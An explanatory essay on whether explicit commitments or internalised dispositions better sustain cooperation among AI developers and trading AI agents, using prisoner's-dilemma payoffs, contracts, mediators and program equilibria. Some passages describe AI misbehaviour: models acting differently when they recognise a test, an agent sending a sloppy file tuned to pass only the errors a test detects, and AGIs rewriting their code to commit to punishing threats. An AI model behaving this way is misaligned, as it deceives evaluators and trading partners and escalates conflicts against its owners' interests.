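# Explicit commitments and internalised dispositions as supports for cooperation among AI developers and AI agents

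## The cooperation problem and the two proposed remedies

In a social dilemma, all parties are better off if all cooperate, yet each either gains by defecting whatever the others do or is led to defect by reasoning about them. Companies that develop advanced AI can face such dilemmas when they decide how quickly to release new systems. So can AI agents, the programs that run on language models and buy, sell or negotiate for their owners. The two main proposals for sustaining cooperation in either setting are explicit commitments and internalised dispositions. An explicit commitment is a stated undertaking about future conduct, such as a pledge, treaty or contract. An internalised disposition is a standing tendency to cooperate without recalculating one's own payoff in each case. Someone who keeps a promise because a court would fine her for breaking it relies on an enforced commitment, while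 someone who keeps it without ever considering what she could gain by breaking it has a disposition.

### The prisoner's dilemma and two readings of it

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented about 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will choose. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, give the game these payoffs, with the payoff of the player on the left first:

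| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two players each start with 1 unit, and a player who cooperates gives up that unit so that the other receives 2. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

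Suppose two AI developers each have a new model almost ready. Each can cooperate by delaying release for some months of safety work, or defect by shipping on schedule. If both wait, neither loses ground and both run less risk, but if only one waits, the other takes the customers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival American firms soon voiced support. It also identifies the obstacle shown in the table: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

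Two AI agents that trade for different owners might agree to swap datasets. Each can send a carefully cleaned file or a sloppy one that looks much the same. Cleaning a file lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. If each owner gets 1 when both files are sloppy, the payoffs match those in the table.

The prisoner's dilemma fits the agents by construction, but whether it fits the developers is open to dispute. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which models AI safety risks as games, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a game in which each party does best by cooperating if the other does too, and defects only for fear of cooperating alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that advocates of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human abilities across the board) describe a prisoner's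 dilemma, but argues that they have the payoffs wrong. Racing, it argues, adds to the risks and makes the opponent more likely to race, so it may not serve the racer's own interest.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an artificial race in which the payoffs and the level of risk determine whether two players do better by both playing safe. In any one round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each, so a single round poses no dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that accumulated risk wipes out an unsafe player's winnings. Two safe players therefore do better only if p is above 9/68, or about 13 per cent.

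A developer's incentive for restraint therefore depends heavily on how much of the danger it creates falls on itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so self-interest leads them to hold back when the risk is high enough and to race when it is low. Cooperation is harder in a prisoner's dilemma, where self-interest in a single round gives no reason for restraint and a remedy is needed.

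### What makes a commitment more than talk

Announcing an intention to cooperate does not change the payoffs in the table. As *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out, the players already have all the relevant information, and each has reason to defect whatever the other says or intends. Even a binding promise to cooperate unconditionally fails, because the other player then gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. A player can solve this problem with a conditional commitment to cooperate if and only if the other player does. The other player then gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, because both would defect.

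Real commitments match this to varying degrees. For any of them, it helps to ask separately whether the party has stated it, whether others can see a breach, and whether the party would lose anything by breaching it.

A public pledge may satisfy only the first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the charter of OpenAI, another leading developer, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Anyone can read the clause, but it leaves wide room for judgement about which projects are value-aligned and how close to AGI they must be, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. The clause also names no penalty. It is therefore close to what game theorists call cheap talk, an announcement that requires no sacrifice to make and carries no penalty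 if broken.

An agreed pause could work better. Felstead's possible forms of collaboration include joint testing of models and an agreement to stop development when a model breaches certain safety thresholds. With both in place, rivals could see for themselves that a model had breached a threshold. A developer that continued anyway would lose reputation, though perhaps nothing else.

A legal contract adds a penalty for defection. If a court reliably takes more than 1 from a lone defector in the game above, cooperation becomes the better reply to cooperation. A self-executing contract can instead remove an outcome altogether. Suppose the two trading agents submit their files to a program that tests both, exchanges them if both pass, and otherwise cancels the deal. Neither agent can then get a clean file in return for a sloppy one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls devices that alter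 incentives "soft" and devices that remove options "hard", and notes that smart contracts, which are agreements written as computer code, can work without a central authority. A commitment is binding when something prevents its breach or reliably penalises it.

A mediator can serve the same purpose. Players may delegate their move to this third party, which chooses it by a public rule. The rule might be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.

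For developers, the hard part is often detecting a breach, because outsiders may not yet know about a company's most capable model. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer lag between internal progress and deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement. This is too strong as a general rule about promises. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod gives the example of diamond dealers, who exchange goods worth millions on a verbal pledge and a handshake. They can do so because they know they will deal with one another repeatedly. The conclusion is much more plausible for a promise about a single release that might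 decide the race.

### What counts as a disposition

Cooperation alone is poor evidence of a cooperative disposition, because other things produce the same behaviour. The most important is strategic cooperation, in which a party cooperates only while it benefits from doing so. A supplier cooperates strategically if it delivers good work to win the next order. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* similarly distinguishes AI agents that comply with a norm to avoid the consequences of breaking it from those that comply without such strategising.

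Altruism is different again, since it concerns what a party wants. A player who gives the other's payoff more than half the weight of its own will cooperate in the game above, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. But because it decides by weighing payoffs, it would also break a promise whenever doing so did more good. Conversely, a person can keep bargains with people she dislikes. The Foundation's list of agent properties separates altruism from trustworthiness, by which it means keeping commitments even when doing so is disadvantageous.

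A player may also cooperate because it has not noticed that it would gain by defecting. The Foundation warns that "strategic incompetence" of this sort in today's language models could give false reassurance. Its later text, *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, cites a finding by Li and Shirado (2025) that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. This could be because weaker models had been cooperating by oversight, or because the training that improves reasoning changes the models' inclinations. The finding alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

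Honour is probably the most familiar human example of a disposition. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks why any species would evolve emotions about keeping an agreement after the other side has done its part and can offer nothing more. It argues that a capable AI could get all the practical benefits that honour brings people without having anything like honour. Such a system would cooperate strategically and have a good reputation. The argument is about how minds might work and isn't based on experiments, but it identifies when a strategic cooperator should behave differently from an honourable one, which is once the other side has nothing left to offer.

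### Why the last round helps, and why it does not settle the matter

When both players know that a round is the last, neither can reward or punish what the other does in it. A strategic cooperator should therefore defect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, looked for this defection in ten-round games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten. Affonso puts the usual human cooperation rate in the final round at 10 to 20 per cent.

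Affonso leans towards crediting Claude with a disposition and Gemini with a strategy, but there are other possible explanations. Affonso concedes that the cooperative models may just not be inclined to apply backward induction, the reasoning that starts from the final round and works back to the first. Defecting in round ten, the last, doesn't require backward induction, but a model could plausibly cooperate there because it overlooked that the game was ending. An altruist would also cooperate in round ten. The prisoner's dilemma is so famous that models have very likely met it in training, and the Cooperative AI Foundation points to evidence that models can behave differently when they recognise a test.

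Defection in the last round is also ambiguous. A player may be willing to cooperate with anyone who cooperates, and defect at the end only because it expects the other player to defect. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, avoided this ambiguity in an experiment with human subjects. The second mover in each pair had to say in advance what he or she would do in four cases: if the first mover cooperated or defected, and if the round was or was not the last. If a second mover chose to defect in the last round even when the first mover had cooperated, an expectation that the other player would defect could not explain the choice.

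Cooperation in their main treatment fell from 48 per cent in earlier rounds to 15 per cent in the last. Of the second movers' strategies, 33 per cent returned cooperation in every round except the last, 6 per cent returned it in every round, and 44 per cent defected throughout. Most of the cooperation was therefore strategic, at least among students with no practice at the game. The main treatment had only thirty pairs, so 6 per cent represents about two people.

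### Reciprocity as a third possibility

Two parties who keep meeting can also cooperate without a written agreement or a disposition to cooperate, by answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a computer tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won by cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. According to Axelrod, reciprocity requires no messages, commitments, trust, altruism or central authority.

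His best-known illustration comes from the trenches of the First World War, where small units that faced each other for long periods often refrained from shooting to kill, against orders from their own high commands. One soldier explained in 1915 that his side left the enemy's ration wagons alone because if you stop the enemy from drawing his rations, "he will prevent you from drawing yours."

Reciprocity sustains cooperation only if the parties have a large enough chance of meeting again, neither knows which meeting is the last, and each detects a defection soon enough to respond. Axelrod thought the need for early detection was decisive in arms control, where agreements can be stable only if they meet it. Reciprocity also makes field evidence hard to interpret. If two developers go on sharing safety findings for years, reciprocity alone may explain it, and what they signed and the character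 of their staff may have contributed nothing.

### How developers differ from agents

According to Felstead, the leading AI companies are private firms with an incentive to beat competitors and win market share, whatever they say in public. Any disposition such a firm has exists only in its staff, habits and governing documents, and new owners or a new chief executive can override it. A firm can at least sign a contract and answer for it in court. But competition law complicates agreements between rivals. Regulators may see a joint pause as a restriction of output, and Felstead argues that even the possibility of a case can put companies off collaborating.

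An agent's dispositions come from training. Its developer can copy them exactly into thousands of agents and can change them in the next version, perhaps unintentionally. Affonso measured a cooperation rate of 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and 6 per cent for the later GPT-5 Mini. An owner who upgraded from one to the other would have made their agent much less cooperative towards everyone else. Agents also act for owners, who receive the gains from defection. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues object to relying on prompts or training to make models kinder, because this works only if users and model providers choose to do it. They propose changing the rules of the interaction so that even a selfish agent does best by cooperating.

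To test whether commitments or dispositions better sustain cooperation, an experimenter can take a pair that cooperates in the game above and change one condition at a time. The experimenter can raise the lone defector's payoff above 3, hide some defections from the other player, bring in a new partner each round, or announce that the next round is the last. Cooperation based on a binding commitment should continue with new partners and as the end approaches, as long as the penalty exceeds the gain from defecting and somebody notices the breach. Cooperation based on a disposition should continue when defections are hidden and in the last round, though the definition of a disposition doesn't specify how much temptation it can withstand or how it fares against a partner who exploits it.

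## What game theory shows about commitments

### Cooperation with no agreement at all

Two players who have signed no agreement can still keep cooperating if they are likely enough to meet again. Suppose they play the game above repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ, the continuation probability, that they play another. Suppose also that both follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each player cooperates until someone defects and then defects in every later round.

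If both keep to it, each gets 2 in every round. The next round happens with probability δ, the one after it with probability δ², and so on, so each can expect 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects today gets 3 now and 1 in each later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

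The numerator is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and the denominator is the difference between the lone defector's payoff and the payoff from mutual defection. At δ = 1/2 the expected length of the game is only two rounds, so cooperation is possible here even when the players expect few future rounds. The threshold rises with the temptation to defect. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, it would be 3/4.

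The threat behind grim trigger is credible because, once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect for good and can do no better than defect too. Tit for Tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournament, deters defection at the same threshold, but its threat is less credible. If two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one slips and defects, the other is supposed to retaliate, which gives her payoffs of 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. If she lets the slip pass, she gets 2 every round. Letting it pass is worth more whenever δ is above 1/2, so a partner who works this out has less reason to fear retaliation.

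Punishment need not last for ever, either. Mutual defection lowers the defector's payoff by 1 in each round, so n rounds of it deter defection if δ + δ² + … + δⁿ is at least 1. One round is never enough, but two are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and three if it is at least about 0.54.

None of this works if both players know which round is the last. In a game of ten rounds, nobody can respond to a defection in round ten, so both players defect then, whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine as well. Backward induction repeats this step back to round one, and the players end up with 10 each instead of 20. The same argument applies if they know only that the game cannot go beyond round one hundred, because it can start from that round. A random end with no upper limit blocks the argument, which is why Tewolde and colleagues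 call it crucial that players do not know when repetition ends.

Backward induction works only if each player is sure that the other will follow the argument through every step. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro mostly cooperated until the last round, although backward induction implies no cooperation at all. The argument predicts play in the last round much more reliably than in the first.

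### When a breach can go unseen

So far each player has seen every defection. Often she would not. An agent that receives a sloppy file may never trace the errors it causes back to the file. Let q be the chance that the other player notices a defection before the next round, and suppose that an unnoticed defection changes nothing. Defecting once gains 1. With probability q the other player notices and punishes, which costs the defector 1 in every later round, a loss worth δ/(1 − δ). Defection therefore doesn't pay if qδ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which gives

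δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If players notice every defection, δ must be at least 1/2, as before. If they notice half of defections, it must be at least 2/3, and if they notice a quarter, at least 0.8.

The formula assumes no false alarms, meaning that nobody ever mistakes cooperation for defection. Under grim trigger, a single false alarm ends cooperation for good. If both players see the same alarm, and it goes off with probability e in a round in which both cooperated, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2e). With q at 1/2 and e at 1/20, δ must be at least 0.71 instead of 0.67. The bigger problem is that two honest players can expect a false alarm to end their cooperation after about twenty rounds, if the game lasts that long. Shorter punishments limit this damage but deter defection less.

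Cooperation is even harder to sustain when each party has only a private impression of what the others did, because one may start punishing another that does not know why. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) studies firms in this position that repeatedly decide whether to disclose their security breaches to one another. It applies a theorem by Kandori and Matsushima on what sufficiently patient players can achieve if they report their private observations to each other. Talk that does not directly affect payoffs could not help in the single-round game, but it can help here because each firm now knows something that the others do not.

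### A contract that pays the victim

A contract can support cooperation between players who will never meet again. Suppose both sign an undertaking that a player who defects on a cooperator will pay her an amount f. Against a cooperator, defecting now brings 3 − f, which is less than 2 if f is more than 1. Against a defector, cooperating now brings f instead of 0, and this beats the 1 from defecting if, again, f is more than 1. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does. With f = 2 the payoffs are especially simple:

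| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and no longer needs to guess what the other will do.

Because the contract pays the fine to the victim, it removes the fear of cooperating alone as well as the temptation to defect. If a court kept the fine, a player who cooperated alone would still get 0, and defecting would remain the better reply to a defector. Mutual cooperation would be a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own, but so would mutual defection.

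If the enforcer learns of a breach only with probability q, a defector's expected penalty is qf, so f must exceed 1/q to deter defection. The table compares this condition with those for cooperation without a contract.

| Chance that a breach comes to light (q) | δ needed without a contract | Expected number of rounds at that δ | With a contract, f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
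| 1/2 | 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 0.91 | 11 | 10 |

Poor detection thus makes both methods harder to use, but only a contract is limited by what a defector can pay. At q = 1/4 the payment must be more than 4, and a lone defector earns only 3 in the round. The clause does little to deter someone who can't pay, so the parties would have to lodge deposits beforehand. The relevant q is also likely to be lower under a contract, because a court will require proof, while a partner can stop cooperating once fairly sure that the other side cheated.

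### A mediator

Detection drops out of the problem if players can hand over the move itself. Take the mediator described earlier, which cooperates only if both players delegate and otherwise defects for the one who did. Each player now has three options, and these are her payoffs in every case:

| | The other delegates | The other cooperates without delegating | The other defects without delegating |
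|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate without delegating | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect without delegating | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating always gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating on her own. It does as well as defecting if the other player keeps her own move, and better if the other player delegates (a payoff of 2 instead of 1). Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than another option and sometimes better. It carries no risk, because the mediator protects a player who delegates when the other does not.

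No money changes hands and the players need not meet again, but the mediator must control the moves. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a third party that only recommends moves can't resolve a prisoner's dilemma, because players can ignore the recommendation and defecting still gives them a higher payoff. An online marketplace could plausibly hold two agents' files and release them together. A mediator between AI developers would need control over whether each company trains or releases a model, and a company with a hidden training run would only appear to have handed over that control.

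### Programs that read each other's code

Two players can also cooperate without a third party if each can inspect how the other will decide. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes this idea as Moshe Tennenholtz set it out in 2004. The players submit programs, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing a move. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Both programs therefore cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round without penalties.

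*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the program itself to earlier papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Conditional commitments in general go back further. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with pointing out in 1956 that a bargainer may need to commit to a conditional choice. It also describes a 1971 book in which Howard let one player at a time make her move depend on the other's fixed move.

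Adam Tauman Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet generalised the idea in 2010 from programs to any device that lets players commit conditionally on each other's commitments. Their result is a folk theorem, one of a family of results about the range of outcomes players can sustain. In the game used here, players with unrestricted conditional commitments can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each at least 1, the amount each can secure alone. That includes 2 each, but also unequal payoffs. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time, they get 1.2 and 2.4 respectively, and both do better than under mutual defection. Conditional commitments therefore make cooperation possible but don't determine who gets the larger share.

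Requiring an exact copy makes the arrangement fragile, since two programs that differ by a blank line will defect on each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a proof. Its program, which later papers call FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. This result isn't obvious. Each program's choice depends on the other's, so one might expect an endless regress and therefore defection, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

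The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If a proof existed, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a proof does exist, so the programs find it and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different styles. They also never cooperate with a program that defects on them, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

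A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Two programs that simulate each other might never stop, so Oesterheld's version cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes how it otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does in the simulation. Two such programs start nested simulations until one cooperates immediately, and each program above it copies that cooperation. Against this program, one that always defects earns only 1 + 2ε on average, which is less than the 2 from cooperating if ε is below 1/2. With three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε their expected number grows exponentially.

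These results assume that each program has all the relevant information about the other. Private information can prevent a deal even between programs that can read each other's code. For example, a company might gain from revealing a weakness in its model if its partner helps to fix it, but lose if the partner exploits it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let players commit to disclosing private information only if the other side's commitment meets certain conditions. They prove a folk theorem for this setting too, and give conditions under which the players reach an efficient outcome despite starting with private information.

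How much of this applies to real organisations and AI agents depends on how well they can inspect each other. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws, national constitutions, software and model weights as "programs", but few of these are as transparent as the theory assumes. Outsiders can often query a deployed model but can't read its weights, and nobody can yet prove from a large language model's weights how it will behave in a negotiation. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program only a belief about the other. If that belief carries no information, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma again. In their simulations, greater transparency raised both the level of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the level that emerged when more successful programs spread.

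### One theorem for several devices, and its limit

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers most of these devices. It applies to any game with finitely many players and moves in which some combination of moves would give every player strictly more than they get in a given Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection. The players can obtain those higher payoffs in equilibrium if they have a suitable mediator or contract, or if they play repeatedly and δ is high enough. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that each player does best by following their strategy from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. This rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out.

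The theorem also covers players who change partners every round, as long as they can look up one another's history in enough depth. The strategy in the proof labels everyone "good" at the start. A player turns "bad" only by defecting on partners who are all good, and the others then defect on bad players. To apply the labels, a player needs to know whom her partner defected on, and what that person had done before. If the record showed only that someone had defected, she couldn't tell whether they had cheated an honest partner or punished a cheat.

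The theorem shows what players can achieve, but does not guarantee that they will achieve it. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection, with everyone rejecting any contract on offer, is also a subgame perfect equilibrium. This limit is much more serious for some devices than for others. If two players simply meet repeatedly and one always defects, the other does strictly worse by cooperating. By contrast, a player loses nothing if the other refuses when delegating to the mediator described above, or when signing a contract that takes effect only if both sign, provided that signing does not itself lower the player's payoff. With these devices, mutual defection remains an equilibrium only because a player who is certain that the other will refuse is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Even the slightest chance that the other will accept makes accepting the better choice.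 This may partly explain why contracts and mediators did more than reputation to support cooperation among language models in the experiments that accompany the theorem.

### Why separate promises can fail

The contract above binds both players to the same terms. Each player could instead make a separate promise to pay the other for cooperating. Jackson and Wilkie (2000; journal version 2005) show in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* that such promises often fail, even when they cost nothing to make, everyone knows all the payoffs and a court enforces every promise.

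In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two people can each contribute to a public good. If both contribute they get 2 each, and if neither does they get 0. A lone contributor gets −1 while the other gets 4. One player can get the other to contribute alone by promising to pay her slightly more than 1 for doing so, because the payment turns her −1 into slightly more than 0. The payer contributes nothing and keeps almost 3, which is better than the 2 from contributing together. Counter-promises don't prevent this, since a player can cancel any payment she is offered by promising to hand it back. Each player can therefore insist on almost 3, but they can't both get it because their payoffs add up to at most 4. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that players use such promises to turn the game to their own advantage, which doesn't necessarily lead to the best outcome for all.

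Tewolde and colleagues cite the paper as showing that unilateral promises of this kind will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That is true for Jackson and Wilkie's payoffs but not in general. In the game used here, getting one player to cooperate while the other defects also takes a payment of just over 1, but the defector has only 3 to pay it from and ends up with slightly less than 2. Mutual cooperation can survive if each player promises exactly 1, though both are then indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If they promise more, either can reduce her own promise and keep the difference.

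The remedy is to stop players from setting terms alone. In Tewolde and colleagues' contracts, payments take effect only once everyone has accepted them. The order of moves also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that promises made in turn allow more outcomes that are efficient, in a certain sense, than promises made simultaneously. Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions such as bonding agents and third-party adjudication to appear where free promising fails.

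### Gaps, enforcers and second thoughts

Most research on why contracts fail looks at more mundane causes. Jackson and Wilkie list the cost of contracting, information that only one side has, limited enforcement and acts that no outsider can verify. Contracts can also fail because of events that nobody foresaw. For example, two developers might agree to stop training when a model passes a threshold on a set of tests, and then find that the tests don't measure the next dangerous ability.

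A gap of this kind is worse than a low q. If inspectors catch a random quarter of all breaches, a large enough payment can still deter a defector. But if they catch every kind of breach except one, a defector will choose that kind, and no payment for the other kinds will prevent this. The agent that wants to send a sloppy file will learn which errors the test can detect and fix only those.

Parties can partly address this by relying on repeated dealings to discourage conduct the contract doesn't cover, or by giving an arbitrator the power to fill gaps later. In repeated dealings, a partner can stop cooperating over conduct that no clause forbids and no court could establish, as long as she sees it and values the relationship. But a contract that leaves the parties better off after a breakdown can weaken the threat of ending the relationship, and an arbitrator with wide discretion is less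 predictable than a fixed rule.

A further objection is that whoever enforces a contract may have reasons not to. A mediator could take a bribe, for example. In the game here, a player gains at most 1 if the mediator defects for her while cooperating for the other player, so she would offer a bribe of at most 1. Suppose that the mediator charges a fee for each job, loses all later business if it cheats, and otherwise has a 0.8 chance of another job each time. A fee of 0.25 is then enough to keep it honest, because the future fees are worth 0.25 × 0.8/0.2 = 1. The pair can afford this fee, since they earn 2 more in total by cooperating than by defecting. The mediator's honesty still depends on the chance of another job, but that job can come from any pair. A marketplace that serves thousands of pairs therefore has a long future even if no pair meets twice. The threat of losing business works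 only if clients find out about the cheating, and it works less well for a mediator that serves two or three giant companies and oversees one decision that matters more than all the others.

Parties may also agree to set the penalty aside. After a defection under grim trigger, both players face an endless run of 1s, and both would gain by agreeing to start afresh. If they foresee that they will forgive, the threat deters nobody. A punishment that the victim prefers to forgiveness avoids this problem. For example, a defector might have to make amends by cooperating for one round while the victim defects, after which both return to cooperating. The victim gets 3 in that round instead of 2, so she has no wish to waive the punishment. The defector gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 a round later, so the punishment deters her if 2δ is at least 1. The same condition makes her willing to make amends,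 since if she refused she would only face the same demand in the next round. The threshold is δ = 1/2, the same as for grim trigger, so in this game the players lose nothing by choosing a punishment that can survive renegotiation.

The payment f in the contract has the same advantage. It moves money from one party to the other without destroying any, so the victim has no reason to waive it once it is due. Contracts are more vulnerable to a change in circumstances that makes *both* signatories prefer defection. Two firms that agreed to a pause can release each other from it whenever both would rather race, however much the pause matters to everyone else. Only a third party with a right to object could prevent that.

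### The race to commit first

The lopsided deals that the commitment folk theorem allows create a different danger. Suppose one player can commit before the other, and announces that she will cooperate 60 per cent of the time if the other always cooperates, and will otherwise always defect. The second player gets 1.2 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so she accepts if she cares only about her payoff. The first player then gets 2.4 instead of the 2 that an even deal would have brought. Each player therefore wants to commit first. If both commit to this demand before learning of the other's commitment, neither meets the other's condition, so both are bound to defect and get 1 each.

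Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences are prone to commitment races. They threaten anyone who is likely to yield, and they yield to credible threats themselves. The simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once. Kokotajlo counts an agent as first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, while the other learns of its commitment and adapts to it, regardless of which agent commits earlier in time.

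In Kokotajlo's AI example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish any bully. Their standards of fair division differ slightly, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. Neither wanted this, and either would have avoided it by thinking longer before committing.

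Kokotajlo argues that even agents this capable might not avoid the danger, because the advantage of committing early pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. They might be less wise at that point than people are now, and even wiser agents could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated. To the objection that people rarely make ruinous threats, he replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its code, and could make it more credible than a human can. He adds that he isn't certain the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) offered a solution in April 2025. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and hoped only that the proposal could still keep a small clash between commitments from escalating into disaster.

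The worry is weaker in the symmetric game used here than in a negotiation with no obvious fair point, because both players can easily identify and aim for 2 each. It is also weaker where a commitment needs the other side's consent, because neither player can impose a contract by moving first if it takes effect only when both have signed. However, a player can still bind herself beforehand to reject every contract except the one that favours her. To prevent this, a rule of joint consent would have to cover the bargaining as well as the final text.

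## What theory shows about cooperative dispositions

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Contracts and mediators keep selfish players cooperating by changing what they get if they defect. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that players can sometimes cooperate without them. He claimed that even in a single round with no enforcement, people can benefit from being the sort of person who doesn't take the gain from defecting.

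Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever brings her the highest payoff given what she expects others to do, so she defects in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects the other player to cooperate, and otherwise defects. Once she expects him to cooperate, she doesn't ask whether she could earn more by defecting. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, describes this cooperation as doing one's part of a joint strategy, a combination of moves that the players have agreed on or would have agreed on if they could have bargained.

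The argument has four premises:

1. People can partly read one another's dispositions.
2. Constrained maximisers cooperate only with people they take to be constrained maximisers, so having the disposition brings chances to cooperate that a straightforward maximiser misses.
3. If these chances are worth more than the losses from misjudging people, a rational person would choose to have the disposition.
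4. If it is rational to have the disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when defecting would pay more.

Simple arithmetic shows when the chances to cooperate outweigh the losses from being exploited. Suppose that players meet at random and that a share r of them are constrained maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for another constrained maximiser with probability e, and he exploits her. In every other case, both players defect and get a payoff of 1.

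With the payoffs used here, a constrained maximiser gains 1 from each successful recognition and loses 1 from each exploitation, so she expects 1 + rp − (1 − r)e. A straightforward maximiser gains 2 whenever he exploits someone, so he expects 1 + 2re. The disposition therefore pays if

rp − (1 − r)e > 2re, which simplifies to p/e > 1 + 1/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/e must exceed | If p = 0.8, e must be below |
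|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.07 |

If players could read each other perfectly, e would be zero and the disposition would always be worth having. If they couldn't read each other at all, a constrained maximiser who cooperated with everyone would have p equal to e, and the disposition would never be worth having, however common it was. Between these extremes, whether it is worth having depends on how well players can read each other and how many others share it. A few constrained maximisers among straightforward maximisers would need to be extremely good judges of character, or to find a way of meeting mainly one another.

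### Choosing a disposition when others are choosing too

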